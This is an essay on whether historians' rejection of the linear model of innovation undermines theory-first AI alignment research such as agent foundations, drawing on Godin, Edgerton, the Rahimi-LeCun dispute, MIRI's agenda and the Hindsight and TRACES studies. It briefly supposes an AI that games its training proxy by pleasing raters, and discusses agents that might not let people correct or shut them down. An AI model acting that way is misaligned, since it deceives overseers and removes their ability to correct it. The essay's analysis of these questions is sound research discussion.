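# Does the historians' critique of the linear model of innovation count against theory-first AI alignment research?

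## The linear model of innovation and theory-first alignment research

The linear model of innovation is the view that innovation begins with basic research and proceeds through applied research and development to production and use. Historians of technology and economists of innovation have criticised the model so thoroughly since the 1980s that few people now defend even parts of it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers take a theory-first approach. They believe that certain theoretical understanding should be in place before anyone builds or trusts very capable AI. This approach resembles the linear model, and some people infer from the resemblance that theory-first researchers have misjudged how reliable AI will come about. Whether that inference is right depends largely on what historians rejected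 and what the researchers believe, both of which are more complicated than the labels "linear model" and "theory-first" suggest.

### The model, stage by stage

*The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) gives the standard sequence as basic research, then applied research and development, and finally production and diffusion. Basic research seeks general knowledge of nature, with no practical end in view. Applied research seeks a complete answer to a particular practical problem. Development turns that answer into a product or process that works outside the laboratory. Production and diffusion bring it into factories and then to its users.

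In the linear model, each stage not only follows the one before it but also depends on it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created to fund basic research, wrote in its second annual report that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in *Innovation is not linear*, Works in Progress). The NSF warned that a country that expanded applied research and development without matching basic research would get only minor improvements to obsolete processes and equipment.

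### Where the model came from

Most writers trace the model to a single document, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), by Vannevar Bush. Bush was an engineer who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency for wartime research. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what the government could do for science after the war. In reply, Bush argued for public funding of basic research, which he called "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that basic research supplied the "scientific capital" from which all practical applications had to draw. He granted that nineteenth-century Americans had made much progress through mechanical ingenuity, building largely on European discoveries, but he thought this approach would no longer work.

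That is a strong claim about dependence, but one can believe that technology draws on science without believing that it arrives by orderly stages. The stages are harder to find in Bush's report. In the same chapter, Bush wrote that basic science leads to useful results by varied paths, and that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. Oliveira (2014), in *Technology and basic science*, quotes Godin's conclusion that the report holds no more than "a rudiment" of the linear model. Bush asserted that basic research causes prosperity, but he never broke the process into its elements or proposed a mechanism. Oliveira also cites Donald Stokes, who wrote in 1997 that Bush never held the neat one-dimensional picture, though he did believe that scientific discoveries are the source of technological progress, however many and uneven the routes between them.

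In Godin's history, the linear model has no founding document. Three groups of researchers assembled it piece by piece: natural scientists linked basic research to applied research, business school researchers added development, and economists added production and diffusion. Some of this happened well before Bush. *The Linear Model of Innovation* (Godin, 2011) examines the "research cycle" that Maurice Holland of the US National Research Council described in 1928, a series of steps from basic research to the sale of a new product. The final stage, diffusion, has a separate origin in anthropology. *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013) shows that anthropologists, after long arguing over whether cultures invent their customs and tools or borrow them, settled on a sequence of invention followed by diffusion, which later scholars of technology adopted.

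W. Rupert Maclaurin of MIT did more than any other economist to put together what people later called the linear model. In a 2006 seminar, Godin credited him with proposing it in the 1940s and 1950s. Maclaurin also helped prepare Bush's report, as secretary of the Bowman Committee, one of four committees whose reports Bush drew on. *A Road Not Taken* (Backhouse and Maas, 2017) reconstructs the committee's work. Its scientists and its research staff held different ideas of how science works, and they agreed on a text that neither group would have written alone.

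Godin argues that the model lasted mostly because of official statistics. Governments classify research spending as basic research, applied research, or development, so anyone who uses their figures starts with the model's categories, whatever they think of the model.

### Whether anyone believed it

David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, goes further than Godin and argues that the linear model is largely an invention of its critics. In *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, he defines the model as three claims: undirected research is the main source of technical innovation, the process is sequential, and the resulting innovation is the main source of economic growth. He writes that no serious analyst held this view, and that people who dealt with research policy knew that the big money went into developing existing techniques for military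 and industrial customers and that inventions came from many places. He quotes Sir Henry Tizard, in effect Britain's chief scientific adviser, who said in 1948: "What is of first importance is to apply what is already known."

On this account, academics invented the model in the 1980s as a description of what their predecessors had supposedly thought. The dates fit reasonably well. Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg published their influential attack on "the linear model" in 1986, and by 1991 Rosenberg was writing that everybody knew it was dead. Edgerton's 2025 essay *Is our problem lack of knowledge or what we know?*, published on the site Sabers en acció, repeats that nobody had ever seriously proposed such a model.

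*In Defence of the Linear Model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2008) shares part of the complaint. It says that a precise definition of the model is hard to find in the critical literature and calls the model to a considerable extent a straw man, though it grants that the model has real defects. Edgerton (2007) points out in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* that academics who would never defend the linear model still write histories of technology that focus on the few fields in which university science mattered most, much as if the model were true.

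Edgerton's claim holds up well for the three claims taken together, but less well for the sequence alone. Holland laid out a sequence in 1928, Maclaurin laid out another, and the NSF declared that each stage depends on the one before it. Edgerton considered and rejected the possibility that the model existed under other names. The NSF passage may deserve less weight, since an agency that funds basic research has an obvious interest in calling it indispensable, but it is still an unqualified assertion of the sequence. The fairest reading is probably that influential people did assert the sequence, often when asking for money, and that very few scholars defended the whole model as an account of how innovation works.

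So the sentence "historians have rejected the linear model" is ambiguous. "The linear model" may mean a rigid theory of stages that had few committed believers, or Bush's looser and much more popular belief that new technology depends on new science. The case against either one rests on the histories of particular inventions.

### How developers make AI systems

Programmers write accounting software line by line, and if it adds up a column wrongly they can find the line at fault. Developers instead train a modern AI system, such as the model behind a chatbot, starting with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. A training algorithm then measures the error and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this process an enormous number of times. Later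 training strengthens whatever tendencies led to answers that human raters or automatic checks scored highly.

Developers train networks because nobody knows how to write down the rules for a task such as summarising a legal letter well. Training finds numbers that make the network perform the task without anyone having to state the rules. Developers therefore choose the data, the shape of the network and the scoring method, but not the procedure that the finished network carries out. They also can't simply read that procedure off the numbers, though researchers in a field called interpretability have recovered fragments of such procedures.

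This creates a difficulty for alignment because the training score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A network that tries to help its users and one that produces whatever raters tend to approve of may score equally well during training but behave differently in a situation that training never covered. Tests show how a system behaves only in the cases that somebody thought to test. Developers rely heavily on iterative design, in which they build a system, watch it fail, and correct it. Theory-first researchers doubt that this will be enough for systems much more capable than their makers.

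### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealised agents model the world, reason and make decisions, and of whether people can correct them. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It is correctable if it would let people change its goals or switch it off, even when either would get in the way of what it is currently trying to do. Researchers set aside how an agent might be built, hoping to find facts that hold for any sufficiently capable system, whether a neural network or something else. The field began mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

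One problem typical of the field is how an agent can reason about a world that includes the agent. Textbook theories of rational choice treat the agent like someone playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, sends in moves and receives pictures, and the game contains no copy of the player's brain. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world it reasons about, so a complete model of that world would have to include the system itself, with its model inside it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, named this subject "embedded agency" in 2018.

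The problem arises in very simple choices. Suppose an agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of what it would get in each case, then takes the option with the higher proven payoff. Now suppose it finds a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. It therefore takes the $5. This makes the absurd statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false.

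Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that such a proof exists for some agents of this design. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. The agent's circular reasoning has this form. Although nobody plans to build a robot that picks up banknotes this way, the example matters to agent foundations researchers because a sensible choice requires some notion of what would happen if one acted otherwise, and they have no agreed definition of that notion for an agent that can inspect its own program.

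MIRI itself has largely stopped doing mathematical alignment research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its two best-known figures, published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Other researchers continue the mathematical work outside MIRI.

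### Other theory-led programmes

Several other research programmes are related to agent foundations. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to extend the theory of machine learning so that it gives provable bounds on how far an agent can fall short of the best achievable behaviour. Kosoy was still publishing on its foundations in 2025, in particular on agents whose hypotheses can describe the world only in part. John Wentworth began the natural abstractions programme, which explores the conjecture that different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. If they do, people could locate their own concepts inside an AI system. Wentworth and David Lorell published theorems in 2025 on when the concepts in one model must translate into those of another.

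The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for formal explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does, using mathematical arguments that are less strict than proofs. By 2025 its researchers had settled on a concrete test for such an explanation. It should let someone estimate the network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

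Guaranteed safe AI is the closest of the group to engineering. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others set it out in 2024. They propose that a verifier check an AI system against a mathematical model of the world and a specification, which states exactly what the system must and must not do. The resulting guarantee would be a proof or bound on the system's behaviour that holds relative to the stated specification and assumptions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed related work through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

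These programmes put theory first to different degrees. The Alignment Research Center studies trained neural networks, while much of agent foundations does not rely on any facts about neural networks. None of these programmes has yet produced a method that the developers of leading AI systems depend on for safety.

### The question

Suppose historians are right that useful technologies have seldom come from basic research through an orderly series of stages, and that people have often made things work before anyone could explain them. Is that history by itself a good reason to be less confident that we should have certain theoretical understanding before anyone builds or trusts very capable AI? Someone could answer no and still expect agent foundations to fail because its mathematics is too hard or too remote from real systems.

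## The argument from history, premise by premise

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that the field had "become alchemy". Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, publicly objected within days, as the AI news site Synced (2017) reported.

While accepting a prize for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht, Rahimi complained that researchers' practical successes had outrun their understanding of the techniques they used. He cited batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a neural network during training. It works very well, but Rahimi and Recht thought that the field did not understand it. He also showed that changing the order in which a computer adds up certain numbers could lead training to a drastically different network. One of his examples turned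 out to be an ordinary software bug. A colleague found that a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that in the history of science and technology, "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the ...". By his account, people had the telescope before a theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. Some of these examples are shakier than others.

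LeCun gave another example from his own field. Training a neural network is like walking downhill in fog over ground with many valleys, and nobody could prove that the walker would end up anywhere good. Rival methods had "convex" training problems, where the ground has a single valley and researchers can prove that the walker reaches the bottom. He said researchers liked being able to prove things, so they abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that the networks worked. He compared this to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

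Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, mostly did not argue back. He wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching, because experts build intuitions by running many experiments, while newcomers see only large models that seem to work by magic. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let experts pass on their insights, and he agreed that alchemical methods speed the field up and fix immediate problems. Recht (2017), speaking for both men in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention" and explained that the rigour they wanted was chiefly better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, rather than more mathematical theory.

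So LeCun's historical claim contradicted little of what Rahimi had asked for. A physicist who isolates one effect at a time does not wait for a theory before building anything, and LeCun agreed that the field needed to understand its methods better. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a 2018 post on the blog Windows on Theory, granted that LeCun was right in one sense but also defended searching under the street light, because it can make sense to start where you can see and work outwards if you want to understand the terrain. The alchemy dispute went on for years, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University was still offering "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?* (2024), a keynote talk at the same conference.

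In LeCun's story, a wrong choice led to a decade of worse results. Others have applied the argument to whether people could safely rely on a system more capable than its makers, a question neither LeCun nor Rahimi was discussing.

### How the argument reached alignment

It appears, a little oddly, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), a post-mortem of a field that Wentworth thinks has gone wrong by working on easy problems. He imagines two new researchers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob takes on an easier problem, has something to show his funders, and stays. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", and his remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill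 of a postdoctoral physicist.

A reader then pasted the whole of LeCun's reply to Rahimi into a comment because its message seemed similar to Wentworth's. LeCun and Wentworth both use the joke about looking for lost keys under a streetlight. In LeCun's version, the person under the light is a theorist who sticks to what he can prove, while Wentworth, who leads a theoretical programme himself, mostly has in mind researchers who choose projects with quick, tangible results. The joke can be used against either kind of research, so it doesn't show which is more likely to succeed.

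In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) drew the inference explicitly. He was very sceptical of the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical, often via dumb hacks and intuitions". He expected people to align deep learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, in much the same way. He also doubted that abstract work on decision theory, of the sort MIRI did, would lead to aligned systems, because he saw alignment as a machine learning problem.

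Aschenbrenner was also dissatisfied with existing practice. Developers were training models on human ratings, and he thought this would probably fail for superhuman systems because people can't reliably rate work they can't follow. He called it embarrassing that the best available plan was to keep improving such methods and use AI systems to help. He expected experiment to solve the problem, but he didn't think the experimenters were on course to do so.

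Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the related claim that deep learning is mostly engineering, in which people advance by tinkering, with limited guidance from theory. Morgan Rogers replied that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering, so safety would gain if some of their experience went into theoretical approaches. Rogers did not claim that iterative engineering could never make AI safe.

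### The premises

LeCun and Aschenbrenner both leave steps out. With the steps filled in, the argument from history against theory-first alignment research looks like this:

- Order premise: people have mostly made useful technologies work before anyone had a theory that explained them.
- Reliability premise: people have mostly made technologies reliable, and not only made them work, before anyone had such a theory.
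- Likeness premise: advanced AI resembles those technologies in the respects that let practice run ahead of theory.
- Dependence premise: theory-first agendas are justified only if theory normally leads practice.
- Conclusion: theory-first agendas, above all agent foundations, misjudge how people will make AI reliable.

LeCun asserts only the order premise. It is the premise closest to the historians' critique of the linear model, but it is a stronger claim. Someone can deny that technology normally begins with basic research without holding that practice normally comes first. Theory and practice may usually develop together, or there may be no usual order.

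The reliability premise is easy to overlook because "it works" can mean many things. A bridge that stands on its opening day works in one sense, but engineers might manage that long before they could promise that a bridge will stand for fifty years in all weathers. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to make networks trustworthy by experiment because they made them capable that way. This inference needs the reliability premise, or something like it. The likeness premise then applies the historical record to a technology that does not exist yet.

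The dependence premise ties theory-first research to the linear model, so that whatever refutes the model also refutes the research. A critic who accepts this premise hardly needs the others. If theory-first agendas are justified only when theory normally leads practice, and theory normally doesn't, then they are unjustified, whatever AI is like. A critic who gives up the dependence premise has more to prove. He must argue from the reliability and likeness premises that practice will probably make AI reliable too, and that developers can therefore do without the theory.

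That longer argument is an induction from a reference class. Insurers reason the same way when they base a new driver's premium on the accident rate among similar drivers. This kind of inference yields a probability at best, and its reliability depends on how well the cases are chosen and how closely they resemble the new one.

The argument from history depends heavily on which cases are chosen, as a small calculation shows. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has happened in *k* out of *n* cases, the probability that it will happen in the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). LeCun lists five examples and says practice came first in all of them, so the rule gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, that practice will come first in the next technology. But this assumes the five are a fair sample, and LeCun picked them to make a point. An opponent who picked five technologies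 in which theory came first could use the same rule to get 86 per cent for theory.

The choice of class also matters. LeCun's class is technology in general, while Aschenbrenner's is deep learning. Deep learning is much more like advanced AI than the telescope is, so the narrower class makes the likeness premise easier to believe. But Aschenbrenner cites progress in making networks more capable, which is weak evidence about making them reliable, so the narrower class can leave another premise with almost no support.

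People often confuse this argument with two others. The first is that theory will come too late, because developers will build very capable AI before the mathematicians finish. This could be true even if theory had led practice in every technology so far. The second is that particular formalisms are mistaken, for instance because they describe agents with unlimited computing power. Judging that claim requires looking at the mathematics, not the history of invention.

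### What MIRI asked for

The dependence premise is unfair to theory-first researchers, because they don't believe that technology usually waits for theory. In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write that theory has often preceded application, but also that "in many cases, application has preceded theory". They claim that certain theoretical insights must come first in applications where mistakes can put lives at risk. They may be wrong about what high stakes require, but their claim is about what people ought to do, and they know that people often do otherwise.

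Hospitals require surgical teams to count the sponges before closing a wound. The rule is not based on a belief that surgeons have always counted them, and it would have been unnecessary if they had.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that practice sometimes leads theory, and they think it could do so all the way to superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Developers might get there using poorly understood heuristics, or rules of thumb, that succeed "for reasons we don't quite understand". Soares and Fallenstein think it unlikely that anyone could align such systems. They also warn that people might build powerful AI long before they have the tools to use it safely, and they chose their research problems partly because ordinary AI research might never get round to solving them.

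Their work on decision theory contains an example of how this could happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Now let an AI system play against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting always pays a dollar more, $3 rather than $2 if the copy cooperates and $1 rather than nothing if it defects. The system therefore defects. But the copy runs the same program and defects too, so each gets $1 when each could have had $2. Soares and Fallenstein suspect that reasoning with this flaw would still be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. If so, developers could build one without first finding the right theory.

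They also describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It oscillated, but it relied on a feature of the room that the experimenters had not planned for, and the same search in a simulated room would not have arrived at this design. Practice had run ahead of understanding, as LeCun would expect. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason for concern, because a builder who doesn't know why a device works can't tell where it will stop working.

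If the linear model were true, MIRI would have had much less to worry about. Developers could not have built superintelligence until scientists understood intelligence rather well, and much of the understanding that alignment requires might have been available when it was needed. The agenda is urgent only because MIRI expects something more like LeCun's history. MIRI and LeCun largely agree about what happens when nobody intervenes, but disagree about whether that is acceptable in this case.

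They also don't want all of the theory first. They distinguish understanding exactly what problem a system should solve from understanding why a particular practical system will solve it, and they say the second has to wait until practical systems exist. They expect that people could hand some of the remaining work to early AI systems, provided people could trust the results. They want enough theory in advance to build a first system that deserves that trust.

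A critic could fairly object to one passage in which MIRI's researchers write that nobody can design a practical chess program without first describing the game as a tree of moves and replies. They support this by contrasting two writers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move, as each step in a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI hoped to do the same for general intelligence.

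Theory leads practice in this story, and as evidence about technology in general it has the same defect as LeCun's list, since somebody chose it because it fits. But Soares and Fallenstein use it to argue something narrower, that before Shannon it would have been hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic, even one that happened to win games. They could be right about that even if most inventors succeeded without a theory like Shannon's.

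The dependence premise concerns what would justify theory-first research, and researchers' private reasons for liking the research don't settle that. Some of them may believe in the linear model without admitting it, since people who enjoy mathematics are probably inclined to overrate its influence, but that wouldn't show that the premise is true.

### Four arguments for agent foundations

Other advocates' arguments might depend on theory usually coming before practice, even if Soares and Fallenstein's argument in MIRI's agenda does not. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sorted the published and informal arguments for this kind of research into four, which they call incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. "Highly reliable agent designs" is MIRI's name for the part of its programme that covers world-models, decision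 theory and reasoning under uncertainty. Rice and Manheim note that advocates have sometimes used more than one of the four arguments or been unclear about which they meant.

The modest argument, incidental utility, is that the research is of some use to AI safety. Its advocates do not claim that it matters more than other work or that alignment will fail without it. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, has argued, for instance, that decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision-making could cause an AI system to go wrong. That would be useful whether the theory arrived before such a system or ten years after it, so the argument does not depend on theory leading practice in AI or any other technology. Rogers's point about where extra effort does most good also applies here.

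Advocates of deconfusion say that people are still confused about basic matters, such as what an agent is or what "would have happened" means, and that alignment is hopeless until they are less confused. They point out that people were once just as confused about infinity, electromagnetism and the origin of species, and later learned to think clearly about them. They also compare building safe AI without such understanding to attempting a Moon landing before anyone had invented calculus.

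These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, but the argument for deconfusion also assumes less than a critic might think. Infinity and the origin of species belong to the history of science, and no technology was held up for lack of them. The Moon rocket is a real case of engineers relying on earlier theory, though it too was picked because it fits. Advocates of deconfusion need only hold that some tasks can't be done without certain concepts and that alignment is one of them. That could be true even if most technologies needed no such preparation. Other objections don't depend on history. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that people might clear up the same confusions by studying machine learning systems. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubts that a less confused but still imprecise account would help much with alignment, because errors creep in when people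 build further reasoning on it.

Precise specification looks most like the linear model. Its advocates hope for a theory of rational agency so exact that people could use it to design an advanced AI system they understand from first principles, without having to rely on whatever methods are popular. Theory would come first, then a design, then a working machine, so the order premise has some force against this approach. If few technologies have developed this way, that is a reason to doubt that this one will.

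It is still not a reason to accept the dependence premise. According to Rice and Manheim, precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and satisfactorily predict how at least one advanced AI system will behave. One success would be enough, whether theory led practice in most other technologies or in almost none. The objections they report are about AI specifically. Shah doubts that any theory of rationality will be exact enough, and Paul Christiano seems to think that good reasoning may be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that the resulting descriptions might demand too much of any practical system.

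Prediction is more ambitious still. Its advocates want a theory that would let people predict roughly what any advanced AI system will do, even one that its own developers do not understand (∀*x* P(*x*)). Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for this, but Wentworth has said it is his goal. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how matter behaves in bulk when calculating it from quantum mechanics would be hopeless.

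Prediction is the most demanding of the four aims, but in one respect it fits LeCun's history best, because a theory that applies to systems built by methods nobody understands can arrive after those systems. LeCun said that calling practitioners alchemists was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory of such engines. Someone pursuing prediction can accept that order, as long as the theory arrives before people entrust the systems with something they must not lose.

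Rice and Manheim also combine the arguments into a single logical expression, leaving out incidental utility because its conclusion is weaker. They say this research is a promising agenda if AI safety matters, safety work based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of three things is true: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help, people can find a precise one and use it for alignment, or they can find one that predicts arbitrary agents. The expression includes no claim about the usual order of theory and practice, so the dependence premise is false of these arguments as Rice and Manheim state them.

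History can still matter to parts of the case for agent foundations. If engineers have usually made dangerous things reliable by trial and correction, and if AI is like those things, then safety work based on machine learning is more likely to succeed, and the case for agent foundations as a top priority is weaker. This longer argument, from the reliability and likeness premises, is more interesting than the short one, and a critic who makes it has to do some history and some thinking about AI.

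One standing objection to agent foundations depends on theory influencing practice. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he feared that the results might help developers build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment. A critic who thinks theorists have little effect on what engineers build will have some trouble also arguing that their work is dangerous in this way.

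### Whether people can reverse the usual order

The critic can reasonably reply that even if MIRI was recommending a policy rather than describing what people usually do, a policy needs some evidence that people can carry it out. Insisting on a diagnosis before treatment is sensible, unless nobody can diagnose the disease yet. Likewise, "understand it first" is poor advice if people can seldom understand a technology before they have it. If practice has nearly always come before theory, perhaps that is because the reverse is so hard to achieve.

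This answer replaces the dependence premise with a weaker one, that theory-first agendas are justified only if there is a reasonable chance that theory can come first in this case. That seems right. What counts as reasonable depends on what the researcher is asking for. If he wants a few dozen people to work on the theory while others try other things, a small chance may be enough, and Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once. If he claims that alignment is hopeless without the theory and that this work should therefore take priority over everything else, he needs a much better chance, or very good reasons to think that the alternatives will fail.

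Soares and Fallenstein did offer some evidence in 2014, citing work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate, yet no opponent can exploit them. Such agents hardly existed in practice, so theorists can evidently learn something about a kind of system before engineers build it. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues added a formal account of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. But results like these are still far from a safe system. Soares and Fallenstein themselves wrote that their problems seemed open to progress in the near term but that it was less clear whether anyone could fully solve them. They had no satisfactory formal account of what makes an agent correctable.

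Wentworth's post-mortem also gives the critic some support, though he did not intend it to. His Alice is able and honest, yet she finds no way to start on the hard problems. He says that physicists who grasp these problems tend to see a way to start at once, and he mentions the researchers he met at a conference on alignment theory. But this is his impression of people whose work he likes, and seeing how to start on the problems is much less than solving them. One reviewer of the post thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems that people can solve.

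The historical record adds less to this than the critic would like, because a count of which came first does not show how often people tried to get theory first. Suppose that theory led in ten technologies out of a hundred. If people had tried hard to work out the theory in advance every time, a new attempt would seem to have a one in ten chance of success. If they had tried in only twenty cases, the chance would seem to be one in two. LeCun explains the usual order by saying that theorists are not drawn to a complex phenomenon until it has practical importance, which suggests that attempts were rare.

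This should not reassure a theory-first researcher too much. People who tried to work out the theory first may have chosen technologies where it looked easy, and nobody chose alignment for that reason. The success rate among past attempts would then be too high an estimate for alignment, while the rate among all technologies would be too low. Counting cases therefore won't give a usable number. It would be more useful to study the few occasions when people worked out the theory of a machine before they could build it, and to ask what they based the theory on.

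A second way to make theory come first is to slow practice down. The international halt that Soares now wants would do this, whereas in 2014 he and Fallenstein asked only for an early start on the theory. The history of telescopes and steam engines has little bearing on whether governments could agree on a halt and enforce it, which is a political question. But a halt would put theory first only if theorists could make progress while it lasted, with no superhuman system to study, and the critic doubts they could.

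## What the history of invention shows about theory and practice

Critics of the linear model often conflate three claims: that people had working devices before they had theories of them, that most inventions do not come out of scientific research, and that engineers have a large body of knowledge they did not get from scientists. Only the first is the order premise, but most of the statistics people quote for it are about where inventions come from.

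An invention can owe nothing to recent research and still depend on older theory. An engineer who designed a radio in 1960 might have used nothing from the previous twenty years of physics journals, and anyone who traced her ideas would correctly report that recent research had contributed nothing. But she would have relied throughout on James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which was then almost a century old, so her radio would not be an example of practice coming before theory.

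### Project Hindsight

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the war, and it wanted to know what the money had produced. The resulting study concluded with *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), published by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including ballistic missiles, sea mines and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they compared each with the equipment it replaced and looked for science or technology that the older equipment had not used. They asked the engineers who had used it where they got it, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached whoever had the idea. The teams documented 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. Colonel Raymond Isenson,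 who directed the study, estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

The teams classed 91 per cent of the 710 events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only two events came from basic research not aimed at a practical need.

Isenson's remarks on the few scientific events bear more directly on the order premise than that result, which is about sources. In a sense, he wrote, recent research that had improved weapons was a "mop-up" effort. Engineers were already using a technology with some success but didn't understand in detail how or why it worked, and then scientists analysed it. For instance, engineers had trouble extracting information from their radars, so researchers developed filter theory, which engineers used to build far better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers led to studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water,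 and then to quieter propellers. In these cases practice came first, as LeCun would expect, but the engineers needed the theory to get the performance they wanted.

Hindsight is much weaker evidence about older science. The teams ignored everything before 1945. They also left out any science that the older equipment had already used, so their method gave Maxwell's work no credit for a radio-guided missile that replaced another radio-guided missile. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering states in the report that none of the scientific events would have been possible without one or more of the great theories, such as thermodynamics or quantum mechanics. Isenson added that counting the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would give a total far larger than the number of recent events. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could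 have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids.

Another weakness is that the teams gave every event the same weight, so the transistor, which changed the whole of electronics, counted for no more than an improved component in one torpedo. Isenson accepted that equal weights made sense only within a single weapon system, where each of a hundred or more events contributed a little.

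Many scientists took the early results as an attack on basic research. AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* describes this reaction and reports that federal officials denied that the study had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general. The officials were right, given what the teams had left out.

### The TRACES study

The NSF, which funded basic research, paid for its own study, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They sorted the important events into three categories: non-mission research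 (done for the sake of knowledge), mission-oriented research, and development and application.

The IIT Research Institute classed about 70 per cent of the events it traced as non-mission research, and concluded that such research had provided the origins of all five innovations. Its tracing for ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than fifty years before the first commercial use.

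The usual explanation for the disagreement is that TRACES looked further back. It went as far as the 1850s, while Hindsight stopped at 1945. For missiles whose development began in the mid-1950s, the 1945 cutoff left only about ten years of earlier work to examine.

The TRACES figures let us check how much this matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 per cent of its non-mission events had already happened, but only 38 per cent of its mission-oriented events. If the researchers had thrown away everything older than that, then of every 100 events they would have lost 49 of the 70 non-mission ones and kept 21. They would have kept between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were development work, which comes late. Non-mission research would then have made up between 41 and 53 per cent of what was left. Ten years before an innovation, 85 per cent of the non-mission events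 and 62 per cent of the mission-oriented ones had happened, so with a ten-year cut-off the share would have been between 26 and 48 per cent.

The shorter period explains a good deal of the disagreement but not all of it, since the Hindsight teams classed only 9 per cent of their events as science of any kind. Much of the rest probably comes from what each study counted. The TRACES researchers stopped when an innovation first appeared, while the Hindsight teams continued through the engineering of a complete weapon. Each TRACES team also had considerable discretion in classifying its own events. If somebody developed a new material, the Hindsight teams called it technology, but a TRACES team could call it non-mission research.

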